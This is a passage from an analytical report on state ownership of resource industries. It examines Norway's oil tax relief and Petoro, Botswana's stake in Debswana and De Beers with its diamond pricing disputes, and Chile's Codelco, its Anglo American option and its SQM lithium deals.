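The state's shares had little to do with these limits. A government can grant fewer licences, and it can order production cuts through the permits that every field needs, whether or not it owns part of the field. The carry may even have slowed development by making weaker prospects unattractive to the companies. Statoil also had to take half of every licence, so a government that wanted the new company to learn the business had a reason not to grant too many at once.

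### Tax incentives, new licences and lawsuits

From 2005, the treasury refunded 78 percent of exploration losses in cash to companies with no profits to deduct them from. The number of companies on the Norwegian shelf rose from 30 in 2000–2002 to more than 50 in 2007–2011, though Lund dates the start of the rise to 2003. After a wave of mergers, the number had fallen to 24 by the start of 2025. The refunds led to more drilling, but they made the tax more neutral and did not favour bad projects.

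The tax relief of June 2020 could make a project that lost money before tax profitable for the company. To keep suppliers busy during the pandemic, the Storting let companies immediately deduct 124 percent of their investments when calculating the special petroleum tax. The treasury in effect paid close to nine tenths of the cost of a new project while still taking 78 percent of its income. A project that cost 100 and brought in 80 would lose 20 before tax, but the company would pay about 12 of the cost and keep 17.6 of the income. The relief applied to plans submitted by the end of 2022, and *Oil and Gas in Norway*, a law firm's overview, attributes the large number submitted to it. Rystad Energy counted five new fields under development in the SDFI at the start of 2024. Many of these projects may have been profitable without the relief, since gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine.

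The government still awards new licences in well-explored areas every year, and in January 2026 the state took a direct share in 20 of these licences. Licensing rounds for less explored areas have met more resistance. The Socialist Left Party, whose votes the government needed for its budgets, twice got the 26th round postponed, the second time until 2025.

Environmental groups have fought the expansion in court, with mixed results. Greenpeace and the youth organisation Natur og Ungdom challenged Arctic licences the government awarded in 2016. They lost in Norway's Supreme Court in 2020. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the claimants' rights but held that states must assess the emissions from burning the oil before allowing extraction. In a separate case, an Oslo court ruled in January 2024 that the government had unlawfully approved three North Sea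 fields, Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil, because it had not assessed those emissions. The state was defending its approval of fields it partly owned, and Breidablikk and Tyrving still produced more oil for the SDFI in 2025 than in 2024.

### Whether ownership makes the state want more oil

Petoro argues for expansion. In its annual report for 2025, its chief executive, Kristin Fejerskov Kragseth, urged the industry to "explore more, invest more", because production will start to fall in the early 2030s. The state also instructs Petoro to push for keeping old fields open longer, which may not serve the state's finances. Removing a platform is expensive, and companies that want a return of 13 or 14 percent a year gain more from postponing that expense than the state does, because the state uses a rate of 7 percent. The economist Michael Hoel found in a 2018 report for the petroleum directorate,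 which Kvadsheim cites, that companies therefore tend to keep fields open longer than is best for the state.

But the state would want most of this oil produced even if it owned none of it. It receives 78 percent of a field's profit through taxes alone, and about 85 percent if it also holds a 30 percent share. Those seven points are unlikely to explain why the government is eager to produce. Coastal jobs and Europe's need for gas after 2022 are more likely reasons, and both would exist without Petoro.

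In 2020 the state, as an owner, even had reason to oppose some projects that the tax relief encouraged. Petoro pays no tax, so it gained nothing from the relief. If a project cost 100 and brought in 80, a 30 percent state share would lose 6, giving Petoro a commercial reason to vote against it. But Petoro almost always votes with the operator, so it is unlikely to have stopped many such projects.

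## Botswana's half share and the price of its diamonds

Norway can tax its oil at an official price because unrelated companies trade similar oil every day. Rough diamonds have no such price, and Botswana sells most of its stones to the company that owns the other half of its mines. The state's income therefore depends on the price its partner pays as well as the size of its share.

### The mines, De Beers and the sales agreement

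Debswana, founded in 1969, runs four diamond mines in Botswana, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised the government in its latest negotiations. The state and De Beers each own half of Debswana. The state also owns 15 percent of De Beers. The London-listed mining group Anglo American owns the other 85 percent and is trying to sell its stake.

A separate agreement, which the two sides renegotiate every few years, settles who buys Debswana's stones. De Beers buys most of them and resells them to its regular customers. The state's trading company, Okavango, buys the rest.

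The state therefore earns money from a diamond at several points. Debswana pays it a 10 percent royalty, tax on its profits and half of any dividend. De Beers has long put the total at about 80 percent of Debswana's profits. The state also receives 15 percent of any dividend De Beers pays.

### From 15 percent to half

Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in September 1966. *The Botswana - De Beers Paradox* (2026), a memo from the diamond trading platform IDEX, recounts that De Beers geologists found the Orapa deposit five months later. The government took 15 percent of the company that De Beers set up to mine it. Orapa opened in 1971 and was very profitable. The government asked for better terms, and by 1975 it owned half of the company.

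This looks like the obsolescing bargain, since De Beers had already built Orapa and could not take it away. Yet De Beers kept investing, and in 1982 it opened Jwaneng with the state, which became one of the most valuable diamond mines in the world. A half share of such rich deposits was still worth having, and De Beers needed the government's permission for each new mine.

De Beers probably also gave up part of the profits to keep control of Botswana's diamond sales, a reason few mining companies share. In the 1970s it sold most of the world's rough diamonds through a single channel and kept prices up by limiting supply. Botswana could have broken that system by selling its stones elsewhere. But Botswana had no good alternative to selling through De Beers. When Zaire left the channel in 1981, the price of its stones dropped, and it returned two years later.

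Botswana's stake in De Beers came out of a slump in the early 1980s, when Debswana stockpiled diamonds that it could not sell at a good price. In 1987 De Beers bought the stockpile for cash and about 5 percent of its own shares. The state's holding later rose to 15 percent. In 2011 Anglo American agreed to pay $5.1 billion for the Oppenheimer family's 40 percent of De Beers. Botswana had the right to join the purchase and raise its holding from 15 to 25 percent for about $1.3 billion, but it declined. Angola now expects to pay $180 million for a 10 percent stake.

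### What ownership brought in

Ownership accounted for 58 percent of the Botswanan government's mining revenue between 2000 and 2012, according to Lundstøl's *Revenue Sharing in Mining in Africa* (2018). Lundstøl divides mining's share of government revenue by its share of the economy, so a country where mining makes up 20 percent of the economy and provides 30 percent of revenue has a ratio of 1.5. The study calculates this ratio for 1994 to 2013 in five countries that together produce more than 70 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's key minerals. Botswana's ratio was much higher than those of Ghana, South Africa, Tanzania and Zambia. If those four had matched it, they would have collected additional revenue worth 2 to 13 percent of GDP each year.

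Similarly, an earlier study, *Low Government Revenue from the Mining Sector in Zambia and Tanzania* (Lundstøl, Raballand and Nyirongo, 2013), found that Botswana and Chile, which both own large parts of their mining industries, did best in its sample. In most years the two governments earned more from ownership than from tax. *Botswana's increasing state ownership in the mining sector*, an opinion piece in the Botswanan newspaper Mmegi, described this finding as having enormous implications for all of Africa.

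That goes too far, because the ratio adjusts for the size of a country's mining industry but not for how profitable it is, and Jwaneng earns far more per dollar of cost than a typical gold mine. A government with a poor mine cannot reach Botswana's ratio by buying half of it. Lundstøl also found that government revenue depended mainly on tax, prices and production levels.

The 58 percent share for dividends is hard to reconcile with De Beers's figure of 80 percent. If the state receives 80 of every 100 in profit and owns half the shares, tax and royalties must take 60 and leave 40 for the owners. The state's dividends would then be 20, a quarter of its 80. For dividends to make up 58 percent of the state's income, tax and royalties could take only about 27, and the state would receive about 63 in total. Botswana's budget tables have often put royalties and dividends on one line, which may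 explain part of the gap.

Botswana could have raised the same money through a high enough tax without owning any shares, as in Norway. But Debswana shows that a half share in a very profitable mine can pay a government well for decades, unlike Ghana's free 10 percent share.

The slump in diamonds has cut this income. Laboratory-grown stones, which are chemically the same and much cheaper, have taken customers from mined ones. The average price of De Beers's rough diamonds fell 32 percent, to $105 a carat, in the first half of 2026. De Beers lost $113 million before interest, tax and depreciation in those six months (Mckay, 2026, *Consortium moves to finalise De Beers acquisition from Anglo American*). Debswana's output fell from nearly 25 million carats in 2023 to about 15.1 million in 2025.

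A mine's profit falls faster than the price of its diamonds. If a mine's costs are $80 a carat, a fall in price from $154 to $105 cuts its profit by two thirds, from $74 to $25, while a royalty on sales falls by only a third. Diamonds account for about 80 percent of Botswana's exports, and the economy shrank in 2025.

### Who decides what a stone is worth

Unlike ounces of refined gold, rough diamonds of the same weight can differ many times over in value. Sorters divide a mine's output into thousands of categories by size, shape, colour and quality, and then apply a price list. A small change in the grading or the price list changes the value of the whole output. For decades, De Beers drew up the price list and was also the main buyer.

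Suppose that De Beers pays Debswana 100 for stones that would fetch 110 from an independent buyer. Debswana's profit is 10 lower, so at an 80 percent take the state loses 8, and De Beers loses 2 as co-owner. But De Beers also saves 10 as the buyer, so it is 8 better off overall. The state might recover 15 percent of that, or 1.2, through its shares in De Beers, and would still be 6.8 worse off. If it owned 30 percent of De Beers, it would lose 5.6. (The example leaves out any tax that De Beers pays on its gain.)

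A low price reduces every payment from Debswana, including the royalty. A royalty is usually hard to avoid, but it depends on the value of the output, and for diamonds that value is in dispute.

The state hired its own valuers to check the grading and the prices. The valuers make gross underpricing harder, but they can only estimate what a buyer would pay. Selling some of the stones gives better evidence of their market price, and Botswana won the right to do this in a 2011 agreement. De Beers also agreed to move its main sales operation from London to Gaborone, the capital.

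The state founded Okavango in 2012 to sell an initial 10 percent of Debswana's output. That share rose to 15 percent by 2016 and 25 percent in 2020. Okavango receives a cross-section of the mines' output, so its auction prices are directly comparable with what De Beers pays for similar stones.

The auctions don't settle every dispute. Buyers at an auction pay what a stone is worth to them that week, while De Beers's regular customers also pay for a steady supply. De Beers has sometimes held its list prices above the auction market in a slump, as it did in 2024. At such times De Beers would seem to be paying too much by comparison, and a state that received auction prices for all of its diamonds would lose money.

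Average prices can't replace a stone-by-stone comparison either. Okavango sold $457 million of diamonds in 2025, up from $425 million in 2024. Its share of 2025 output was about 4.5 million carats, which works out to roughly $100 a carat. That is close to De Beers's average for early 2026, but that figure covers a different period and includes stones from other countries.

Lucara, a Canadian company that owns Botswana's Karowe mine, has tried another method for its largest stones. The buyer pays according to the estimated value of the polished diamonds a stone should yield, and the two sides adjust the payment after cutting. The seller therefore shares in any gain if the stone turns out better than expected. Using this method for the millions of small stones that Debswana mines each year would be laborious.

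### The agreement of February 2025

The most recent negotiations with De Beers began in 2018. President Mokgweetsi Masisi argued that the terms were unfair to Botswana, and in 2023 he threatened to end the partnership. De Beers replied that the state already received most of Debswana's profits. The two sides agreed on an outline that year but did not sign until 25 February 2025, after Duma Boko defeated Masisi in an election.

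Okavango takes 30 percent of Debswana's output until 2030 and 40 percent from 2030 to 2035. The two sides can extend the ten-year sales agreement by up to five years if it meets certain conditions, and Okavango's share would reach 50 percent only with that extension. News reports such as *Botswana, De Beers sign overdue diamond deal* (2025) gave the increase as 25 to 50 percent and left out this condition.

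The government extended Debswana's mining licences from 2029 to 2054, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised De Beers. De Beers promised a jewellery factory, a diamond-grading laboratory and a training institute. It also promised an initial 1 billion pula (about $74 million), which it paid in October 2026, for a fund to develop other industries. The total for the fund is reportedly up to 10 billion pula.

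Okavango has to buy its stones from Debswana, so it earns only the difference between what it pays and what its customers pay. If prices fall before it sells, it loses money. A larger portion for Okavango leaves the state's ownership of the mines unchanged. The state now knows more about prices and has more control over who buys its diamonds, but it also bears more of the market's risk.

### Anglo American's sale of De Beers

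Anglo American put De Beers up for sale in May 2024, after fighting off a takeover by its larger rival BHP. The value of De Beers has collapsed since Botswana declined to buy more of it in 2012, as the table shows. The 2011 figure comes from Ncube's *De Beers Set to Sell for US$1 Billion* (2026), and the next two come from Bloomberg's *Anglo said to be in talks to sell De Beers* (2026).

| Date | Basis of the value | All of De Beers | Botswana's 15% |
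|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Price Anglo American agreed for a 40% share | $12.75 billion | $1.9 billion |
| February 2026 | Anglo American's accounts | $2.3 billion | $345 million |
| July 2026 | Reported talks with buyers | About $1 billion | $150 million |
| November 2026 | Price Angola expects to pay for 10% | About $1.8 billion | $270 million |

Botswana has a right of first refusal over Anglo American's shares in De Beers. In July 2026 Anglo American chose a preferred buyer, the Global Diamond Consortium, led by Gareth Penny, a former chief executive of De Beers. *Botswana says Anglo picks De Beers buyer* (Benza, 2026) reports that the minister Moeti Mohwasa told parliament Botswana could still join the consortium, buy the shares alone or bring in another partner. The right gave Botswana a say in who became its partner, and therefore much more bargaining power than an ordinary 15 percent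 shareholder has.

Boko originally wanted control of De Beers. allAfrica's *Botswana and De Beers Seal New Agreements for Long-Term Prosperity* reported that he promised in his state of the nation address of November 2025 to use a majority stake to serve national development. But some of the consortium's backers insisted on private control. By October 2026 the plan was for Botswana, Namibia and Angola to own less than half of the company between them, according to MiningMX's *Botswana Nears Agreement to Increase De Beers Stake* (2026).

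On 9 November Boko told parliament that Botswana would double its holding to 30 percent and become the largest single shareholder. Penny's consortium reportedly includes the jeweller Signet and Cartier's owner, Richemont, according to IDEX's *Botswana will Double De Beers Stake to 30%*. Anglo American responded that it was still working towards binding documents. On 20 November the head of Angola's state diamond company said that Angola would pay about $180 million for 10 percent, according to MiningMX's *Angola to pay $180m for 10% stake in De Beers* (2026). For the three states together to still own less than half, Namibia would have to take less than 10 percent.

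Angola's price is well above the $1 billion valuation reported in July. The price may include new money for the company, but the parties have not published the terms. An extra 15 percent would cost Botswana about $270 million at Angola's price, or $150 million at the July valuation.

### Buying more of a shrinking industry

Botswana would pay for its new shares, so it lacks the reason that shareholders who got their shares for free have to favour projects that lose money on average. If De Beers kept losing money at its early 2026 rate and its owners had to cover the losses, a 30 percent shareholder would owe about $68 million a year.

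Debswana's output fell by more than a third in two years, so it does not show a push for growth either. In September 2026 the vice-president, Ndaba Gaolathe, recalled that Botswana and De Beers had stockpiled stones in earlier slumps to support the price (IDEX, *Botswana says Natural Diamond Recovery Need a Stable De Beers*). A country that supplies so much of the world's diamonds by value has a strong reason to hold back supply when prices are low. De Beers may be under more pressure to sell. In October IDEX reported that De Beers's sales volume had risen 71 percent while its average price had fallen 45 percent, which means its revenue fell by about 6 percent.

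The purchase makes more sense as a way to protect what Botswana already owns. De Beers buys 70 percent of Debswana's output and does much of the advertising for natural diamonds, so Botswana would suffer if a new owner cut the advertising or let the company fail. At about $100 a carat, Debswana's output is worth about $1.5 billion a year. If a stronger De Beers raised prices by 2 percent, Debswana would earn $30 million more a year, and the state would receive about $24 million of it. That is a 9 percent return on $270 million, before any dividend from De Beers.

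It is doubtful that a 30 percent shareholder could bring about even that small increase. Laboratory-grown stones are the main cause of the slump, and no owner of De Beers can remove them from the market. Gaolathe argued that uncertainty about the partnership had helped laboratory-grown stones gain ground, which would be a reason to settle the ownership quickly but not necessarily to buy a larger stake.

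The strongest objection is the risk to the budget. Botswana's tax revenue, exports and jobs already depend on diamonds, and new shares in De Beers would lose value at the same time as these fell. Stoddard (2026) argues in *Botswana is gambling with its future by raising its stake in De Beers* that the purchase endangers the country's credit rating. Gaolathe, who is also finance minister, promised that Botswana would not overextend itself. The price is small relative to an economy of about $20 billion, so the larger danger is that the state will feel obliged to rescue De Beers as its largest shareholder.

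Botswana's ownership has encouraged it to defend the industry more than to expand it. The government has joined De Beers in paying for campaigns to revive demand for natural diamonds. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, can gain when the oil price falls.

### Savings and scrutiny

Botswana tried to reduce its dependence on diamonds by saving. In 1994 it set up the Pula Fund, which the central bank manages and invests abroad. Successive governments also followed a guideline that mineral income should pay for investment, including education and health, and other revenue should cover the remaining running costs. Parliament approved spending through multi-year development plans, which made it harder to start expensive projects in a boom.

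Neither the guideline nor the fund has firm rules on how much the government must save or may withdraw. Governments drew on the savings after the 2008 financial crisis, during the pandemic and again in the present slump. By the mid-2020s the government had spent most of its own part of the Pula Fund. The other part belongs to the central bank's foreign reserves. The savings let the state keep paying for services when revenue fell, as intended, but they were too small for a decline that may be permanent.

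Botswana is reputed to be one of Africa's least corrupt countries, but its diamond business is not especially open. Botswana stayed outside the EITI for its first two decades, and Debswana does not publish the valuations on which the state's revenue depends. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether De Beers has paid a fair price.

In the best-known prosecution, Louis Nchindo, a former managing director of Debswana, faced corruption charges over a plot of state land, but he died in 2010 before the trial. In 2019, investigators claimed that 100 billion pula had disappeared from the central bank. The bank denied that any money was missing, and the sum was larger than the country's entire foreign reserves. The resulting prosecution collapsed in 2021.

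Having its own sales company has also exposed the state to a different risk. In 2023 Masisi announced that the state would buy 24 percent of HB Antwerp, a young Belgian diamond company, and that Okavango would supply it with stones. He presented the deal as a way to bring Botswana more of the diamond business and more knowledge of prices. Critics questioned why the state had chosen this company and what it would pay. HB Antwerp's founders fell out later that year, and the state had not completed the purchase when Masisi lost office in 2024.

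Okavango sells through online auctions, tenders reserved for citizen-owned companies, and long-term contracts. In an open auction the highest bidder wins, which leaves officials little room for favours. The other two methods require someone to decide who qualifies, and Okavango will have more stones to allocate as its share rises.

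## Chile's state copper company, its option on a private mine and its lithium contracts

Botswana's main claim on its diamonds is a half share in the mines, while Chile has collected money from its minerals in several ways at once. It owns the copper company Codelco outright, taxes the private mines that produce most of its copper, and leases out its richest lithium deposit. For decades its state companies also had the right to buy almost half of a private copper company at a price set by a formula.

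### Owned mines and taxed mines

In July 1971 Chile amended its constitution to nationalise the mines of three American copper companies. The government set compensation at book value minus "excessive" profits, which it defined as any annual profit since 1955 above 12 percent of book value. By that calculation, Anaconda and Kennecott were owed nothing. The military government that seized power in 1973 later paid both companies, but it kept the mines and combined them into Codelco in 1976. The military government also invited private companies to develop new deposits, and private mines now produce about three quarters of Chile's copper.

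Codelco has paid the state more than $115 billion since its founding, according to IGF, and supplied 11 percent of government revenue between 1990 and 2010. In 1996 it paid $860 for each ton of copper it produced, while private mines paid $156.

That comparison overstates the advantage of state ownership. Codelco's payments included the owner's profit as well as tax, and its mines were old and had largely earned back their cost. Many private mines had opened a few years earlier and were still deducting their construction costs, and Chile charged them no special mining tax until 2006. Since 2024, a large private mine can owe up to 46.5 percent of its operating profit in taxes and royalty combined. The state is entitled to all of Codelco's profit, but it also has to supply the capital for new mines or let the company borrow it.

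The table shows IGF's figures for the taxes, levies and dividends Codelco paid. Output includes Codelco's share from jointly owned mines, and earnings are before interest, tax and depreciation.

| Year | Copper output (thousand tonnes) | Paid to the treasury ($ million) | Paid per tonne ($) | Share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,827 | 942 | 520 | 32% |
| 2017 | 1,842 | 1,366 | 740 | 24% |
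| 2018 | 1,806 | 1,809 | 1,000 | 39% |
| 2019 | 1,706 | 1,000 | 590 | 25% |
| 2020 | 1,727 | 1,292 | 750 | 24% |
| 2021 | 1,728 | 5,548 | 3,210 | 53% |

Codelco paid almost half of the six-year total in 2021, when copper prices were high. Its payments, like Ghana's dividends, rise and fall much more than metal prices.

The treasury still received something in bad years because a 1958 law gave the armed forces 10 percent of Codelco's export sales, mainly to buy weapons. Like a royalty, the levy did not depend on profit. In 2016 copper averaged about $4,900 a tonne, so the levy came to nearly $490 a tonne, most of what Codelco paid that year. Parliament repealed the law in 2019. Codelco still pays the 10 percent, but into the general budget, and the charge will shrink from 2029 and end in 2032.

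Chile still needed tax inspectors even though the state fully owned Codelco. In 2015 the company had to pay $149 million in back taxes. The next year it left a joint venture with China Minmetals after the Chilean tax office raised concerns about exports that passed through a company in Bermuda.

### Old mines and new debt

Copper output from Codelco's own mines fell from about 1.6 million tonnes in 2021 to about 1.33 million in 2023, the least in a quarter of a century, and has hardly recovered since. The remaining ore is deeper and lower in grade. Chuquicamata, an open pit for more than a hundred years, became an underground mine in 2019, and the other large mines have needed rebuilding on a similar scale. Much of the spending on this work only replaces lost output.

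Codelco borrowed much of the money, because governments took most of its profits and the levy was due even in years of losses. Its debt now exceeds $20 billion. If a finance minister takes $1 billion from Codelco while the company borrows $1 billion for a mine, the state gets money sooner but is no richer. Norway's Petoro cannot borrow, so parliament sees each year what the state's oil fields cost.

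Chilean governments have sometimes put money back into Codelco. In 2014 the state promised the company up to $4 billion in new capital and retained profits. In August 2026 the government let Codelco keep its entire 2025 profit of $2,422 million. But *El Fisco mejora la posición financiera de Codelco al capitalizar utilidades* (Vera, 2026) reported that $2,006 million of that was an accounting gain from Codelco's new lithium venture. The decision improved Codelco's debt-to-equity ratio without adding cash.

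### The option on Anglo American's mines

In 1978 Enami, a state company that mainly serves small miners, sold its majority stake in a copper company near Santiago to Exxon. The contract let Enami or another state company buy back up to 49 percent, with an opportunity to do so every third January until 2027.

This was a call option, like the US government's warrant for more Intel shares. Codelco's *A 6 meses del inicio del conflicto* (2012), a pamphlet that puts the company's side of the dispute, argues that the option cost Chile money, because Exxon would have paid much more in 1978 without the clause.

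Exxon reported losses for most of its 24 years as owner of the mine, largely because of interest on loans from its own affiliate in Bermuda, and it paid almost no income tax on the mine. In 2002 it tried to escape the option through a corporate reorganisation. Enami sued, and Exxon settled by recognising the option. Exxon then sold the company for about $1.3 billion to Anglo American, which accepted the option and renamed the company Anglo American Sur. Anglo American later offered Enami $175 million to give up the option. Enami refused and in 2008 transferred it to Codelco for the same sum.

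The contract had two price formulas and required the buyer to use whichever favoured the seller. But neither formula included the growth in output that Anglo American's recent investment of nearly $3 billion would bring from 2012. By late 2011 Codelco could pay about $5.75 billion for a 49 percent stake, which it estimated was worth about $10.7 billion on the market.

Anglo American's accounts for the first half of 2011 valued the option at zero. In August the company offered Codelco $1 billion for it, and Codelco refused. Codelco lacked the cash to exercise the option, so on 12 October it signed a loan of up to $6.75 billion with the Japanese trading house Mitsui. Codelco could repay part of the loan with half of the shares, at a price that valued the full 49 percent at $9.76 billion, according to *World's Largest Copper Producer in $6.75 Billion Financing* (2011), a notice by Cleary Gottlieb,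 the law firm that advised Codelco. Codelco would then have held 24.5 percent of Anglo American Sur and owed only about $1.2 billion.

More than two months before the January window opened, Codelco announced the loan and then its decision to buy. It said it made these plans public because it was about to sell more than $1 billion in bonds, Mitsui had to inform its own shareholders, and a state company needs permission to borrow. But the announcement also gave Anglo American time to act.

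On 9 November Anglo American sold 24.5 percent of the company to another Japanese firm, Mitsubishi, for $5.39 billion, which valued the whole company at $22 billion. Anglo American (2011) argued that the contract expressly allowed it to sell shares before the window opened, and that each share it sold reduced the option. If so, Codelco could now buy only 24.5 percent.

Codelco replied that this would make the option worthless. If the formula price was above the market price, Codelco would not exercise the option, and if it was below, Anglo American could sell the shares to somebody else and keep the difference. The argument is strong, but it would not help Codelco if the contract did permit such sales. A state can avoid this question by writing into the option contract that the owner may not sell the shares to anyone else.

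In November Codelco won an order that stopped Anglo American from selling more shares. In December Anglo American sued, arguing that Codelco had exercised the option outside the permitted window. On 2 January 2012, the first working day of the window, Codelco formally exercised the option for the full 49 percent, and eight days later it sued to enforce the purchase. A Chilean law professor quoted by the Taipei Times (2012) expected such a case to take about five years.

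Codelco and Anglo American settled in August 2012. Codelco's slides on the agreement (Codelco 2012) list its reasons for settling, including market and financing risks, uncertain damages, and the fact that it had no influence over the mines while the case lasted. Codelco formed a holding company with Mitsui, which bought 29.5 percent of Anglo American Sur in two parts at very different prices. Anglo American kept control with 50.1 percent, and Mitsubishi kept 20.4 percent.

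| Transaction | Shares | Price | Implied value of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option formula, by Codelco's estimate | 49% | $5.75 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Mitsui's agreement with Codelco, October 2011 | 49% | $9.76 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Sale to Mitsubishi, November 2011 | 24.5% | $5.39 billion | $22 billion |
| Settlement, Codelco's shares | 24.5% | $1.8 billion | $7.3 billion |
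| Settlement, shares paid for by Mitsui | 5% | $1.1 billion | $22 billion |

Anglo American (2012) puts the formula price for 24.5 percent at about $2.5 billion, so Codelco paid well below even the formula price. Codelco also received a guarantee of minimum dividends and undeveloped mining land next to its Andina mine. It valued the land at $400 million.

At the price Mitsubishi paid, Anglo American's reading of the contract would have let Codelco buy shares worth $5.4 billion for $2.5 billion, a gain of $2.9 billion. Codelco's reading would have given it a gain of about $5 billion. The settlement gave it $3.7 billion, or $4.1 billion with the land. Codelco therefore got more than Anglo American thought it was entitled to, and most of what it had claimed, without waiting for a verdict.

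These were paper gains, based on a price from a year when copper was expensive. Codelco wrote down the stake heavily in 2015, after the copper price had fallen. By then, its indirect share of the mines had also shrunk from 24.5 to about 20 percent. Mitsui had lent Codelco $1.86 billion for the purchase and received more of the holding company when Codelco refinanced the loan.

Codelco and Anglo American now cooperate on their neighbouring mines, Andina and Los Bronces, which work the same ore body. In February 2025 they agreed on a plan to run the mines together, which Codelco's *Memorandum de Entendimiento para el desarrollo de un proyecto conjunto* (2025) sets out. They expect the plan to produce about 2.7 million tonnes of additional copper over 21 years.

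### Lithium rent and the 2018 settlement

Lithium is a metal used in rechargeable batteries. Chile reserves it for the state, originally because of its use in nuclear weapons, and lets private companies extract it only under contract. The state development agency, Corfo, owns the mining rights in the Salar de Atacama, a salt flat in the northern desert with about 90 percent of the country's reserves. Corfo leases them to the Chilean company SQM and the American company Albemarle.

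In 1986 Corfo also owned 25 percent of the company that was to develop SQM's part of the salt flat, according to *SQM*, a critical report by the Chilean environmental group Fundación Terram. Corfo sold its shares in 1995, long before electric cars made lithium valuable. After that, the state had a claim only to rent and tax.

In May 2014 Corfo began arbitration against SQM, which it accused of underpaying rent and breaking environmental rules. The rent claim was small, at least $8.9 million for 2009 to 2013, but Corfo also wanted to end the lease, which accounted for half of SQM's revenue.

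The January 2018 settlement raised SQM's rent, which had been 6.8 percent of its lithium sales. The new rate starts at 6.8 percent on the first $4,000 of the price per tonne and rises in steps to 40 percent on the part above $10,000. On a tonne that sells for $17,000, the rent is about $4,170, up from $1,160.

The contract also prevents SQM from reducing its rent by selling cheaply to its own subsidiaries. Corfo and SQM's *Consolidated and Updated Text of the Agreement for the Salar de Atacama* ties the rent to the price that the final customer or an unrelated buyer pays. It provides for external contract and environmental auditors and for Corfo representatives at the company. Mining Weekly's *Chile's Corfo, SQM strike deal in lithium dispute* reported that Julio Ponce, SQM's former chairman and once the son-in-law of the dictator Augusto Pinochet, had to give up control.

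In return, Corfo raised SQM's remaining lithium quota more than sixfold. SQM had 64,816 tonnes left under its old quota, and the new contract added almost 350,000 tonnes, to be used by the end of 2030. The deal also ended Corfo's case accusing SQM of breaking its earlier contract.

### SQM's payments to politicians

During the years covered by the rent dispute, SQM was also paying Chilean politicians, candidates and people connected with them. It spent about $15 million on them between 2008 and 2015, often against invoices for work nobody had done. Chilean investigators uncovered the payments, and SQM dismissed its chief executive, Patricio Contesse, in 2015.

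The largest penalties came from abroad, as they had for Statoil. SQM's shares traded in New York, and in 2017 the company agreed to pay just over $30 million to settle US charges of false accounting and weak internal controls.

Chilean prosecutors accused former senator Pablo Longueira of taking money from SQM and inserting wording that Contesse had sent him into a 2010 mining tax law. A Santiago court acquitted both men and the other defendants in October 2025, so no court has established that SQM bought a change in the law. The payments are still a warning, because a company whose profits depended on a public lease and a mining tax was secretly funding people who could influence both.

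SQM also fought the tax office over whether the special mining tax applied to its lithium. A court ruled against the company in April 2024, at a cost of about $1.1 billion. By then the state had chosen SQM as its partner.

### The joint venture with Codelco

SQM's lease was due to expire at the end of 2030, and the 2018 contract required Corfo to start a public tender for the next one by June 2027. Under President Gabriel Boric's lithium strategy of April 2023, Corfo instead asked Codelco to find a way for the state to take part in production, and Codelco negotiated directly with SQM. The two companies signed an agreement in May 2024 and merged their lithium subsidiaries into a new company, NovaAndino Litio, in December 2025.

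Codelco owns 50 percent plus one share of its lithium venture with SQM. In return for its half, it contributed future access to the deposit, because Corfo had promised a Codelco subsidiary the lease for 2031 to 2060. SQM gave up half of its business in the salt flat and in exchange can stay there for another thirty years. Codelco's stake resembles the free share that African governments take when they grant mining licences, but is five times the usual size.

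Most of the benefits of ownership start in 2031. Until then each side names half of the directors and SQM decides when they disagree, according to Cámara de Diputados' *Propuesta de conclusiones y recomendaciones* (2025), the draft findings of a congressional committee that opposed the deal. The draft says that Codelco will receive the profit on only 201,000 of the 990,000 tonnes the venture expects to extract between 2025 and 2060, and 23 percent of the profit on an additional quota of 300,000 tonnes. (The end date is probably a slip for 2030, because at the output planned from 2031 the venture would extract 990,000 tonnes in less than four years.)

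Máximo Pacheco, Codelco's chairman at the time, told the committee that the state would receive about 70 percent of what the new production earns until 2030 and 85 percent afterwards. These figures are consistent with rent and taxes taking about 70 percent and Codelco receiving half of the remaining 30. On these numbers, more than four fifths of the state's 85 percent would come from rent and taxes, which it could have kept collecting without owning any shares.

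NovaAndino's first results were good because lithium prices had risen. It earned $1,332 million on revenue of $4,042 million in the first nine months of 2026, nearly seven times the profit of SQM's subsidiary a year earlier (Ibarra, 2026, *Novandino Litio gana US$ 1.332 millones a septiembre*). In the same period it owed Corfo $983 million in rent and the treasury $903 million in taxes (El Dínamo, 2026, *Novandino Litio registra aportes a Chile por más de US$2 mil millones*). The rent and taxes together equal 47 percent of its revenue. The taxes include $272 million of the special mining tax that SQM had contested.

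A change of government in March 2026 brought new people to Codelco. When Pacheco's term as chairman ended in May, he also resigned from NovaAndino's board and blamed a partisan campaign to remove him, according to 24 Horas' *Máximo Pacheco renuncia como director de NovaAndino Litio* (2026).

### More lithium, and who objected

The agreement raised the limit on lithium production from the salt flat. It allows 300,000 additional tonnes of lithium carbonate, the usual commercial form, between 2025 and 2030. From 2031 the venture plans to produce 280,000 to 300,000 tonnes a year, compared with the 216,000 that the 2018 settlement permitted. *Cómo operará el "proyecto a la chilena" de Novandino para extraer litio* (Vera, 2026) reports that the venture wants to spend $3 billion on new technology that would use less fresh water and pump much of the brine back underground.

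Members of Congress objected most strongly to the lack of a tender. The committee found no evidence that Corfo or Codelco had seriously compared a tender with direct talks before choosing SQM, and it complained that Codelco sent it redacted documents. Corfo's head, José Miguel Benavente, answered that a tender risked a fall in output after 2030 that would cost the state between $9.4 billion and $11 billion. Without competing bids, nobody can know whether another company would have offered better terms.

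Atacameño communities, whose land surrounds the salt flat, complained that Corfo had consulted them on two draft contracts but not on the whole agreement. An appeals court found the consultation lawful in October 2025, and the communities took the case to the Supreme Court. Fruit growers feared for the region's water. Tianqi, a Chinese lithium company that owns about 22 percent of SQM, argued that the shareholders should have voted on the deal. Chile's financial regulator disagreed, and Tianqi also went to court.

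Several deputies asked the audit office to declare the agreement illegal. The office's reply of 18 December 2025, Contraloría General de la República's *Oficio N° E217265/2025* (2025), declined to rule on most of the complaints because courts had already decided them. The courts had held that Codelco needed no new law to enter the lithium business and no tender to choose its partner. The office did order an audit of the contract Codelco had signed with its adviser, the bank Morgan Stanley, two months before the government announced its lithium strategy.

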